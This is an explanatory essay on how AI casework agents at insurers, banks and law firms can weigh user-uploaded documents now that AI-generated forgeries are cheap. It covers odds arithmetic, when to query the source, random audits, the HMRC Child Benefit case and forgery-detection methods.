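# How AI agents should treat documents uploaded by users once forgery is cheap

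## What an uploaded document can prove, and why cheap forgery matters

Insurers, banks and law firms have begun to use AI agents for casework. An *agent* here is an AI model that works through a task in steps, calls tools such as databases, and makes or recommends a decision. Much of this casework relies on *uploaded documents*, which are files supplied by the user or customer whose case the agent is deciding. That user or customer usually gains if the agent accepts the documents as true.

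Suppose a dog owner uploads a vet's receipt to claim €180 on their pet insurance. The insurer's agent reads the receipt and finds that the policy covers the treatment. It must then decide whether to pay, and its only evidence about the visit is one file that the owner chose to send.

The vet is the *issuer*, the body named on the document as its source. In other cases the issuer would be a bank, an employer, a hospital, a court or a passport office. The dog owner is the user, who presents the document. The insurer is the firm that relies on it and bears the loss if the receipt is false. The insurer needs to know what the issuer knows, but it gets the file from the user, the one person who profits from a particular answer.

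That route is the document's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and who handled it. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) traces it for identity cards. An authority issues the card under tight controls, a holder carries it, a camera or scanner captures it, software compresses and forwards the image, and a checker decides whether to accept it. Attackers rarely compromise the issuing stage. But a firm that receives an upload sees only the last part of the route and has to infer the rest.

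### Four questions about one file

"Is this receipt genuine?" bundles together four questions:

1. Is the file unaltered since someone made it?
2. Did the named issuer produce it?
3. Is its content true?
4. Does it concern this person?

For an honest receipt, the answer to all four questions is yes, so people seldom separate them. For other files, some answers are yes and others are no.

| File | Unaltered? | From the named issuer? | Content true? | About this person? |
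| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vet's own receipt for this dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A receipt that an image model made from nothing | Yes | No | No | In name only |
| A lost receipt that the customer re-created with AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else's bank statement with the name changed | No | Only the original | The amounts are | No |
| A shell company's invoice for work nobody did | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

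Checks for tampering have trouble with the receipt in the second row, because it was false from the start and nobody altered it. The same limit applies to the *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if a single pixel does. Poynter (2026) explained that a matching hash shows that two people hold the same file, but not what happened in the world. Content Credentials, a scheme for attaching a record of origin and edits to an image, also help with the second question, but they don't establish truth either.

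The changed name in the fourth row comes from an experiment in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which started from 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms belonging to one consenting person. AI agents replaced that person's identity with those of three fictitious loan applicants, producing 134 forged files without changing any amount, date or balance. An agent that added up the deposits in these files would get the real person's total rather than the applicant's.

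Thornton et al. list invoices from shell or non-existent companies among the common tactics in accounting fraud. Asking the issuer may not expose such an invoice, because a shell company will confirm its own paperwork. Even an honest issuer's confirmation can be insufficient. If a borrower's associates pay money into an account to imitate a salary, the bank will correctly confirm that the deposits arrived, but this doesn't show the lender that the borrower has a job.

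Anything the firm knows only from the user's words or files is an *unverified claim*, however official the file looks. An *authoritative source* is the issuer, or a register entitled to hold the fact. A *source query* is a request for the fact, sent to the authoritative source by a route the user does not control. Ringing the vet counts as a source query if the number comes from a professional register rather than from the receipt. A claim becomes a *confirmed fact* when an authoritative source or a valid digital signature has established it. A signature establishes who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, which answers the first two questions but not the third. The *verification status* of a statement is the record of whether anyone has confirmed it, who did so, and when.

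### Why appearance used to count

For most small matters, firms reasonably accepted documents without checking with the source. Finance departments long treated a receipt as proof that a purchase took place. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), that worked while a convincing fake took photo-editing skill or a paid online service. The older methods that Thornton et al. describe were laborious. Forgers wrote receipts by hand, cut and pasted, or changed a figure in basic image software. Karin Verspoor, a computing dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, said in Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) that people who might have considered forging loan paperwork mostly lacked the technical means.

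So a document's convincing appearance was useful mainly because it filtered out dishonest people. Honest customers got a proper receipt when they bought something, while forging one took skill, time and risk, so most would-be cheats gave up or produced something clumsy. Most people who could show a good receipt were therefore honest. The receipt had a high *likelihood ratio*, meaning that it was much more probable if the claim was true than if it was false.

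The skill that forgery required was always a weak filter against organized fraud, because a group can pay for skill or recruit an insider. In early 2026 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reported roughly A$1 billion of suspect home loans to the police. Whistleblowers had accused a mortgage broker and a lender in the bank's private banking division of forging income statements. Information Age's *AI heist* (2026) reported that AI played a part, though neither the bank nor the authorities have said how. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist interviewed for the article, thought the reliance on insiders had not changed in 15 years. Cheap forgery matters most when someone with no accomplice or design skills makes a small claim, such as one for €180.

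### What became cheap

In 2025 and 2026, image models became good enough to produce a whole document, and AI tools became able to edit a genuine file while keeping its layout.

A free image generator can produce a whole fake receipt in under a minute, with realistic paper and consistent items and times, according to PYMNTS. Fake identity documents have become cheap too. OnlyFake, an underground site, sold images of passports and driver's licenses for about $15 each (Das et al.). Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000.

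Edited files pose a different problem because most of their visible content did come from the issuer. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the forged statements kept the issuers' own fonts, layout and page geometry, and experienced loan reviewers passed most of them. The study comes from Scam.ai, a company that works on detecting such fakes, and it used only three reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers in general would miss a fake. But it does show that this kind of editing is feasible on real files from a dozen banks, employers and other issuers.

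Forgery now takes almost no skill or time, though it still carries risk in principle. OurTop10, the research platform behind the mortgage survey that Information Age covered, warned borrowers that a false document can lead to a refused application, a recalled loan or criminal charges. But penalties deter forgers only to the extent that firms catch them, and a firm that judges documents by appearance will now catch fewer. A polished document is no longer much reason for trust, although a clumsy one is still some reason for doubt.

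### How much fake paperwork there is

Nobody has a good count of forged documents. The available figures come from firms with a commercial interest, surveys with imprecise questions, and one official investigation that doesn't mention AI.

The most quoted figures come from AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims. In March 2025, AI-made receipts were 0% of the fraudulent documents its software flagged. By September 2025 the share was about 14%, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), an accountancy body's article citing the Financial Times. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that AI had overtaken the receipt templates people used to get from dubious websites.

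These are shares of the fakes AppZen caught, and the headline about 71% of expense fraud overstates them. The latest figure rests on 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming a total of $148,143, or about $850 per company. AppZen's co-founder said in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes of all kinds are still an extremely small share of the receipts employees submit. The series does show that forgers switched tools within about 14 months. One would expect more forgers when the price falls, but the series can't show whether there are more, and some of the rise may come from AppZen getting better at recognizing AI output.

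Emburse, another expense software vendor, published a much higher figure in June 2026. In its survey, 40% of US employees said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt. PYMNTS breaks this down into 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who re-created a receipt they had lost. (It describes these as shares of the 40%, but they add up to 40, so they are probably shares of everyone asked.) This is hard to reconcile with AppZen's 745 employees at 174 companies. Either AppZen's software misses most fakes, or the survey overstates how common they are, or both. The 6% made fake receipts for real expenses, so an agent that treats every fake file as proof of a false claim will misjudge them.

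In an OurTop10 survey of 1,018 Australian borrowers, reported by Information Age in October 2026, 18% said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan application. Bank statements were the most common kind, and 6% of borrowers had produced pay slips or other proof of income this way. The question did not distinguish truthful documents from false ones, so someone who used a chatbot to tidy up a letter about their employment would count. This means that at most 18% admitted forgery, and the word "fake" in the article's title overstates the data.

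The official figure comes from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime regulator, which does not sell detection tools. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* describes a joint analysis of data from 10 large banks. The analysis found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans, with inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs and falsified documents recurring across the banks. In August, Tchetchenian (2026) reported in *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe* that AUSTRAC had also passed brokers' names to the authorities. Press estimates are much higher. MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud* cites an Australian Financial Review figure of at least A$4 billion across the five largest banks. The true scale and AI's share of it are uncertain, but the investigation is good evidence that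 false documents were getting past large lenders' checks.

### What agents now do with such files

Some AI agents already decide insurance claims without a person. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, published in March 2026, describes how customers upload invoices, software extracts the text, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. Uncertain cases go to staff. In German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims in 2025 went through fully automatically. The checks Allianz names there compare the file with the insurer's own records. They would catch a receipt for an expired policy but not a false receipt from a current customer, because customers know their own policy numbers.

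Such an agent can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is the approval of a case that rests on a forged document or an untrue claim. A *false refusal* is the rejection or accusation of someone whose documents are genuine. For small food-spoilage claims in Australia, Allianz guards against false refusals by sending potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. It also compares the AI's outputs with how claims turned out. This comparison will reveal some errors, but it tends to undercount false acceptances, because an undetected one looks exactly like an ordinary paid claim. Small claims are the natural ones to automate, and in AppZen's data the AI-made receipts were also for smaller amounts, averaging about $100, against $182 for the older fakes made from templates.

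Banks and other financial firms must run identity checks on their customers (*KYC*, or "know your customer"). Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, from May 2026, offers a ready-made KYC agent that assembles a client's file, reviews the source documents and packages difficult cases for compliance staff. Anthropic says users review and approve the work before anyone acts on it. How much this protects the firm depends on what the reviewer sees. If a summary gives a client's income without saying whether it was verified, the reviewer may approve the figure as though somebody had checked it.

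Legal agents work on the documents of a dispute, many of which come from the client or the opponent. The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic extends legal reach with launch of 12 Claude practice area plugins* quotes a post in which Anthropic says its connectors bring a matter's documents, communications and records into its model Claude. Anthropic's litigation tools can also run as managed agents, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal Arrives and the Legal AI Stack Gets Re-Segmented Overnight*. One customer on Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* says it scores every model on more than 24 legal measures, including citation accuracy, ungrounded case quotes, memory leakage and correct refusals. Citation accuracy and grounding are worth measuring, but they test whether the model is faithful to its documents, so a model that quotes a forged contract word for word, with the right page number,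 would score full marks on both.

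## Deciding which documents to check at the source

An agent that quotes its documents accurately still has to decide which to believe. It could send a source query about every upload, but queries cost money and take time, and some return wrong answers that contradict honest people. So in each case the agent needs to estimate how likely the claim is to be false given the document, and how much a query would be worth at that likelihood.

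### What a document does to the odds

To put a number on a document's likelihood ratio, divide the chance that someone with a true claim could show it by the chance that someone with a false claim could. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that the claim is true, after the document = odds before × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, suppose an insurer receives vet claims of $400 each, and 5% of them are false. Before the insurer sees any documents, the odds that a claim is true are 19 to 1. Suppose also that 95% of honest claimants can show a receipt that fits their claim, while the rest have lost theirs or never got one.

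When forgery is hard, perhaps 10% of dishonest claimants can show a fitting receipt. The likelihood ratio is then 95/10, or 9.5. The odds that the claim is true rise to about 180 to 1, and the chance that it is false falls from 5% to 0.55%. When forgery is easy, perhaps 90% of dishonest claimants can show one. The ratio is then 1.06, and the chance of a false claim falls only to 4.7%, so the insurer learns almost nothing from a receipt that looks just as good as before.

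Easy forgery also makes claimants without a receipt less likely to be dishonest. In the hard-forgery case, 49% of them are dishonest, because most cheats can't produce a receipt. In the easy-forgery case, only about 10% are. An agent that still treats a missing receipt as a serious warning will mostly suspect honest people who lost theirs.

The closest measurement of this kind of collapse comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where coders bid for jobs with short written proposals. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting their bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, it no longer did,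 and employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The high-ability workers are in a similar position to honest claimants, who can no longer use a good document to set themselves apart, although a tailored proposal isn't a forgery.

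### When a query is worth making

A source query pays for itself when:

P(false) × loss × detection rate > cost of the query + P(honest) × wrong-mismatch rate × harm to an honest person

The left side is the query's average saving. The loss is what the firm would pay on a false claim, and the detection rate is the share of false claims that the query exposes. The right side is the query's cost, including the harm when the source wrongly contradicts an honest customer, perhaps because a clinic misspelled a name or lost a record.

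For the $400 claim, suppose a query costs $3 and exposes 95% of false claims. Suppose it also wrongly returns a mismatch for 2% of honest claimants, causing each of them $100 of harm in delay and hassle. The table shows how the answer changes as forgery gets easier, with dollar amounts rounded to the nearest ten cents.

| Dishonest claimants who can show a fitting receipt | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is false | Query saves | Query costs |
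| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.55% | $2.10 | $5.00 |
| 24% | 4.0 | 1.3% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.7% | $10.20 | $4.90 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 4.7% | $18.00 | $4.90 |

Asking the vet is a waste of money in the first row and clearly worthwhile in the last. The insurer breaks even when about a quarter of would-be cheats can forge a convincing receipt, so asking can be worthwhile even when many of them can't.

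The $100 figure for harm assumes that a mismatch leads to a delay and a few phone calls. If the agent instead stops money that someone needed for rent, the harm might be $1,000. With the other figures in the last row unchanged, the query then loses about $22 on average. The break-even harm is about $790. The value of a query therefore depends heavily on what the agent does with a mismatch, and an agent that responds with a question can justify checking many more claims than one that responds with a refusal.

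A mismatch is also weaker evidence of a false claim than it may seem. With easy forgery, about 70% of the mismatches in this example come from false claims and 30% from honest people. With hard forgery, only 21% come from false claims, because so few false claims remain.

### How forgers respond to checking

The share of false claims, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends partly on how the firm checks. Economists have studied this problem for decades.

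*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who knows a fact, wants a decision maker to believe something more favorable, and bears a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The model also covers a sender who submits evidence that is costly to falsify. When the cost is very high, reports stay close to the truth. As it falls, senders exaggerate more, and a growing number with different facts make the same top claims, so the decision maker can't tell them apart. The decision maker expects exaggeration and discounts every report for it, so they aren't fooled on average, but a sender who reports the truth looks worse than they are.

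The effort of falsifying, a dislike of lying, and penalties after an audit can all deter people from lying. AI has reduced the effort. A firm can't reverse that, but it can partly make up for it by auditing.

Could the firm design a stricter document test instead? Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, worked out the best possible test when applicants can secretly falsify what goes into it. The answer depends on how much falsifying costs:

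- If it is expensive, the test can sort applicants perfectly. The designer sets the pass mark above the real requirement, high enough that no unqualified applicant finds it worth faking. Qualified applicants who fall just short do fake their way up to it, which is harmless because they deserve approval. (People who re-create a lost receipt for a real purchase are doing something similar.)
- If it is somewhat cheaper, the best test has to approve some unqualified applicants, because otherwise they would fake a top result.
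- If it is cheap, the test also has to reject some qualified applicants.
- If it is free, a test gives no useful information unless it can detect the falsification itself.

Demanding more paperwork or sharper scans is a poor defense against cheap forgery because the applicant still supplies the documents. Querying the source avoids this problem, since the applicant doesn't handle the answer.

Checking a document at its source costs money, and Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analyzed when that money is well spent. In this model, a customer knows the size of their own loss, but the insurer can learn it only through a costly check. The insurer can't base an unchecked payout on the size of the loss, because the customer would report whatever paid best. So when checks can't be random, the best contract checks every claim and leaves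 small losses uninsured, much like a deductible.

Townsend then showed that random checks can do better. If a customer would lose badly by lying, the insurer can skip some checks and the customer will still prefer to tell the truth. Both sides save the cost of the skipped checks. The proof uses an example with two possible outcomes and assumes that a check is never wrong, which is too optimistic for real queries.

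### Why small claims need random checks

When forgery is easy, the query rule breaks even at a claim of about $109. An agent that applied it mechanically would pay every smaller claim without asking anyone, and people who forge receipts would find this out. They may not need to know the threshold to stay under it, because the AI-made receipts AppZen caught already averaged about $100.

The *inspection game*, a standard model of law enforcement, helps show how many checks are enough. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives its usual solution. The share of people who cheat settles at the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, and the share inspectors check settles at the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. Cheating rises until inspecting becomes worthwhile, so a firm that finds a cheaper way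 to check documents at the source should expect less fraud as well as a smaller bill for checking.

Suppose someone files a false claim for $100, and getting caught would cost them $1,000, counting the lost payout, the canceled policy and the trouble of finding another insurer. If a check exposes a false claim 95% of the time, then checking about 10.5% of claims at random is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. At $4.90 per check, this costs the insurer about 50 cents per claim. If the insurer instead paid every claim unchecked and 4.7% of them were false, it would lose about $4.70 per claim.

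The calculation no longer holds if the insurer's only response to a forged receipt is to refuse payment. A forger would then lose nothing by trying, and would still get $100 one time in twenty even if the insurer queried every claim. Random checks therefore need a penalty beyond refusing the claim. But a heavier penalty also does more harm when a check wrongly flags an honest person, so the insurer should impose it only after a fuller investigation than a single query.

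Ishikawa and Fontanari reject the usual solution's implication that harsher penalties don't reduce cheating at all. In their simulations, people copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the odds, and heavy penalties suppress cheating. Oddly, so do light penalties that barely exceed the gain from cheating, while medium ones work worst. The model is too simple to use for setting penalties, but one of its results matches a familiar risk. When inspectors were very scarce and cheating started out rare, cheating took over. A firm can end up in that position if it finds little fraud, concludes that its checks are wasteful and cuts them.

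The firm can also use random checks to estimate its base rate, the share of all claims that are false. Past claims can't supply this because some forgeries were never caught. At the illustrative rates, 1,000 random queries about small claims would cost $3,000 and produce about 64 mismatches. Staff would need to follow up every mismatch, since about 19 would come from honest customers. Ordinary code should draw the sample so that neither the customer nor the agent's impression of the customer affects who is in it.

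### What a wrong flag costs an honest person

The harm term in the query rule is easy to underestimate, as HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, found in 2025. HMRC used travel records from the Home office, the UK interior ministry, to look for people who had moved abroad and were still receiving Child Benefit. Although nobody had forged anything, problems arose because HMRC treated an official record as better evidence than it was.

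The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a promising pilot by HMRC, the UK's tax authority. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants to match against travel data. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and removed the 12% of matches who evidently still had a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people while it investigated, and found 61% of them ineligible. Roughly 1,400 people therefore lost their payments for a time without having been found ineligible. They made up only 0.7% of the sample but 39% of the people HMRC flagged. When most people are honest, even a low error rate can produce a large share of wrong flags.

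For the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, and in each case it stopped the payments before asking for evidence. For trips to most European countries, it sent people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

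HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave updated figures in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. In some 14,400 of about 23,700 closed cases, the person had been eligible all along. In Northern Ireland, this was true in 744 of 826 cases, or 90%. Many people there fly out of the UK and come home across the land border with Ireland, so the records showed them leaving and never returning.

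Even the count of 9,300 ineligible people may be too high. HMRC ended payments to anyone who didn't reply, and the count jumped from about 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, then gradually fell. Some of those people were probably eligible but never answered the letter.

The travel data recorded bookings and intentions, and the Home Office had warned that they couldn't establish where someone lived. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Payroll records don't cover self-employed people, so a check that quickly clears an employee can leave a self-employed person under suspicion merely for lack of a record.

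HMRC's estimate that the program would return £14 for every £1 spent left out this harm, because it only compared the fraud and error prevented with the cost of preventing them. HMRC had expected eligible people to face a small administrative burden, but it handled more than 22,500 calls and couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long payments took to restart on average. HMRC pointed out that complaints and compensation stayed low, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. But many people who lose money for a few weeks never claim compensation, so it is a poor measure of harm.

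HMRC restarted the program in March 2026, initially with a cap of 50 new cases a week. It made the payroll check the first step again, simplified the forms, and now gives people a month to prove their eligibility before it stops any payments. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July involved ineligible people, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The final share could be higher still, because the earliest cases to close in the first rollout mostly involved eligible people. Better checks before contacting anyone seem to have made the program fairer and more accurate.

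### How much fraud to tolerate

A firm that uses the query rule knowingly pays some false claims. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer who worked at the payments company Stripe, argues that this is normal and right. He points out that a shop could stop a lot of card fraud by requiring a handshake with every buyer, but it would sell very little. Even an extra field on a checkout form loses some customers. So businesses with high margins, such as streaming services, accept a lot of fraud, while sellers of games consoles, which have thin margins and are easy to resell, hold more orders for review.

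This argument is strongest when the firm that sets the tolerance also bears the losses. McKenzie concedes that with identity theft, firms can take risks at other people's expense. A tax authority can instead be too strict, because it doesn't lose customers when it sends people a 14-page form. Decision makers in either position should deliberately count other people's losses when setting the rule, since their own accounts won't include them.

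One argument for checking every document is that most firms know little about their own base rate of fraud. McKenzie's *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes* describes subsidized daycare in Minnesota, where state investigators believed that more than half of all reimbursements were fraudulent. Other officials counted only fraud that had led to a conviction and declined to estimate the total. If half of all claims were false, a claim backed by the hard-to-forge receipt from the example would still have a 9.5% chance of being false, which would easily justify a query on a $400 claim. Checking everything also leaves forgers no threshold to stay under, and the firm doesn't have to decide which customers look suspicious.

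Automation could make queries very cheap, which strengthens this case, but it doesn't remove the harm from wrong mismatches. If the query in the hard-forgery example were free, it would save about $2.10 per claim and do about $2.00 of harm to honest people, so it would barely be worth making. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes the same tension for institutions in general, warning that burdensome verification shuts out legitimate people while lax verification invites manipulation.

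Checking every document at the source makes sense when a query costs pennies, the source keeps good records and a mismatch leads only to a question. Otherwise, it is better to check documents that meet a set threshold, plus some others at random. Firms must still make any check the law requires, such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, even when this policy would skip it.

### Choosing what to do next

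The agent has five possible next steps.

| Step | When to take it |
| --- | --- |
| Accept | The source has confirmed the facts that matter, or a query would cost more than it saves and the random draw didn't pick this claim |
| Query the source | The expected saving exceeds the expected cost, the random draw picked the claim, or the law requires a check |
| Ask for other evidence | The source can't answer or has no record, or the mismatch is minor, such as a misspelled name |
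| Pass to a person | The source contradicts an important fact and the user disputes it or can't explain it, or the agent suspects forgery, or a mistake would do serious harm |
| Refuse | The claim would fail even if everything in it were true, or a source has contradicted an important fact, the user has had notice and time to reply, and a person has reviewed the case |

When forgery-detection software flags a document, the agent should usually check with the source. The warning is one more piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio that depends on how often the software is wrong. If the source doesn't reply, the agent shouldn't count that as a mismatch, since a clinic, for example, may have closed down or be slow to answer its email.

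When the agent asks for more evidence, it should ask for a different kind. In the easy-forgery example, a second document that is just as easy to fake would only reduce the chance of a false claim from 4.7% to 4.5%, and every honest customer would have to find one. Confirmation of the card payment would be worth much more if it came directly from the customer's bank.

Refusing a claim is also different from accusing someone of forgery. An insurer can decline to pay because nobody could confirm the treatment, and keep the claim open in case the clinic finds its records. An accusation can follow a customer to other insurers, so it needs evidence that this person knowingly submitted something false. A fake receipt isn't enough, since it may replace a real one that was lost. In either case, the customer should learn which fact failed the check and which source contradicted it, and should be able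 to appeal to a person who can overrule the agent. A customer who is told "The clinic has no record of a visit on May 3" can check this and correct it, perhaps by pointing out that the appointment was under their partner's name.

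## Inspecting the file for signs of forgery

An agent can inspect an uploaded document without contacting anyone, so it usually does this before checking with the source. It can look at the page, read the hidden parts of the file, redo the arithmetic, and compare details within the file and with other files. Each of these methods catches some forgeries, but nothing in a file except a valid digital signature can prove that the named issuer produced it. A document without one is still unverified after it passes inspection.

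### Appearance

Visible signs of forgery include mismatched fonts, uneven spacing, broken background patterns and blurred edges around a changed word. AI editing leaves fewer of these flaws than older methods did, but how many depends on the language. Das and colleagues asked image models 200 times to fill in fields on identity cards. The models wrote valid characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese ones and 6% of Bengali ones. Checking for invalid characters can therefore help expose a forged Bengali document but will rarely expose an English one.

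Some researchers think the danger is overstated. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested public image models including Stable Diffusion, Qwen and Flux. The models imitated the surface of identity documents but did not reproduce the structural and forensic details that experts examine. This is less reassuring for an agent that receives a photo than for a border officer holding a passport, because the agent can't test special inks or raised surfaces in an ordinary image.

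People are poor at spotting forged documents when they have only the image. *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026) tested more than 3,000 receipts and forms in which OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had changed a total, date or transaction number. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, about the same as chance. The study also found that GPT-Image-2 couldn't reliably recognize its own forgeries.

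*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 people with five multimodal models, which read images as well as text, on 1,235 receipt images. The people were better at seeing visual flaws but worse at telling which receipts were fake, possibly because a receipt can look perfect and still contain arithmetic errors.

### File structure and metadata

A PDF's *metadata* can include the file's creation date and the name of the program that made it. The file may also contain bookmarks, hidden text or traces of earlier versions. If a bank statement's metadata lists a photo editor, the agent has a reason to ask about it.

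In the forged loan files made by Ren and colleagues, the original holder's name remained in the bookmarks of some pay stubs, and two filenames also revealed the original identity. None of the three reviewers mentioned either clue. Their PDF viewers may not have displayed the bookmarks, but software can read both the bookmarks and the filenames every time.

Metadata is still weak evidence. It contains whatever the last program wrote, and the sender chooses that program. Honest customers also change it when they merge several statements into one file, print a web page to PDF or scan a letter. Some image models label their output as AI-made, but Das and colleagues warn that these labels can disappear when a file changes format. A label is good evidence that AI made or edited the file, but its absence is almost no evidence either way.

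### Arithmetic and format rules

An agent can check whether the items on a receipt add up to the total, whether the tax matches the rate, and whether a hospital discharge comes after the admission. It can also check the format of an account number. Many account numbers include check digits, which a formula derives from the other digits, so a randomly invented number usually fails this check.

Agents should extract the numbers and use ordinary code for these calculations, instead of relying on a model to judge whether a receipt looks altered. In *AIForge-Doc*, a test of AI-edited receipts and forms discussed below, the forged totals were drawn to match the surrounding print and not calculated from the item prices, so adding up the items should expose some of them. GPT-4o did no better than chance when asked in a single prompt whether any number had been altered.

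Some systems combine the two approaches. *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to list visual oddities and contradictions in the text, then check the two lists against each other. One example is a baseball card that gives a batting average of .381, although its hits and at-bats work out to .281. The card also implies that the player turned professional at five. On one set of altered text images, DocShield's combined score for detecting, locating and explaining the changes was 23.4% higher than GPT-4o's. It takes about 35 seconds to process a high-resolution image, which is acceptable for an insurance claim but slow for a live conversation.

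Writing rules for detecting forgeries in every type of document takes a lot of work. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) explores whether language models can write these rules as Python code for an existing verification system. It tests first whether the code runs, then whether the rules catch forgeries the models have not seen. A written rule has an advantage over a detector's score because staff can read it and a customer can respond to it.

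Real receipts can break the rules too, since discounts, tips and rounding can make a total look wrong and vets sometimes mistype a date. Passing the rules also proves little, because they can only expose a forger who got a calculation or format wrong. The loan files kept all their original amounts, dates and balances, so any arithmetic that worked in the genuine statement also worked in the forgery.

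### Agreement within and across files

A bank statement may print the account number in both the summary and the detailed pages, and the two should match. Across files, a taxpayer number should be the same on every tax form, and the salary on a pay slip should appear among the deposits on the bank statement.

An October 2026 study by Ren and colleagues shows how often experienced people notice such disagreements. They hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors and paid each $25 or $30 to review one fictitious applicant's files. The reviewers knew the work was for research but not that the files were forged. The editing had left mismatched identifiers in many of the 134 files, and the researchers deliberately left them in.

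The reviewers returned 132 judgments. They marked 115 files as clear and 15 as suspicious, and said that two didn't give enough information. The researchers then compared every stated concern with the 47 genuine originals. Only 14 judgments (10.6%) raised a concern that traced back to an edit, and all 14 were about identifiers. Nine were about account numbers that differed within a file, three about taxpayer numbers that differed across files, and two about letters whose account no longer matched a brokerage statement.

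None of the reviewers' concerns about appearance corresponded to an actual edit. In seven savings statements, they thought transactions looked cropped or edited, or the background looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. They also flagged three files for a large transfer, an empty account and some tax amounts that seemed to be missing digits. All of these features were genuine, so the reviewers would also have suspected an honest applicant with the same paperwork.

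Reviewers noticed a problem in 9 of the 23 files with an internal mismatch, 5 of the 78 that only mismatched another file, and none of the 31 without a mismatch. Comparing identifiers across more than 40 files is tedious for a person but easy for software, which could have found a mismatch in 101 of the 132 files. An agent that finds a mismatch should report it as a specific fact, such as "the account number ends in 4471 on page 1 and 9082 on page 3", so that someone can check it.

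A real system would also flag some honest people. Applicants have several accounts, move house and change their names, and banks hide different digits of the same account number. The study couldn't measure how often this would happen, because it included no genuine files as controls.

The 10.6% figure is a rough guide at best. It comes from only three reviewers, each of whom saw a different package. One of them reported mislabeled results and changed 18 judgments from suspicious to clear. The first author, who works for the detection company Scam.ai, alone decided which concerns traced to an edit. Lenders' own staff might look harder than freelancers on a small fixed fee. But these forgeries contained known mistakes, and the study didn't test files without them.

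A firm can also compare a customer's files with records from elsewhere. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) suggests that accounting staff check a screenshot of a transfer against their own ledger, which the sender doesn't control. Comparing uploads from different customers can expose a batch of fakes made in the same way, even when each one looks fine by itself. Das and colleagues describe a system that grouped similar images among 20,448 Canadian identity documents and found 276 fraud cases, 222 of which existing detectors had missed.

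### How well detection software does

A forgery detector is a model trained to estimate whether an image is altered or AI-made. Researchers often measure its performance by *AUC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two commercial AI image tools to change a single numeric field in real receipts and forms, producing 4,061 forged images. They tested three systems on 812 of these and 812 genuine images. TruFor, a general-purpose detector, reached an AUC of 0.751 and was right about 73% of the time at its best setting. DocTamper, which specializes in documents, reached 0.563, and GPT-4o reached 0.509. TruFor did about as well as guessing on fakes from one of the two editing tools, although that result is based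 on only 85 forged images. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

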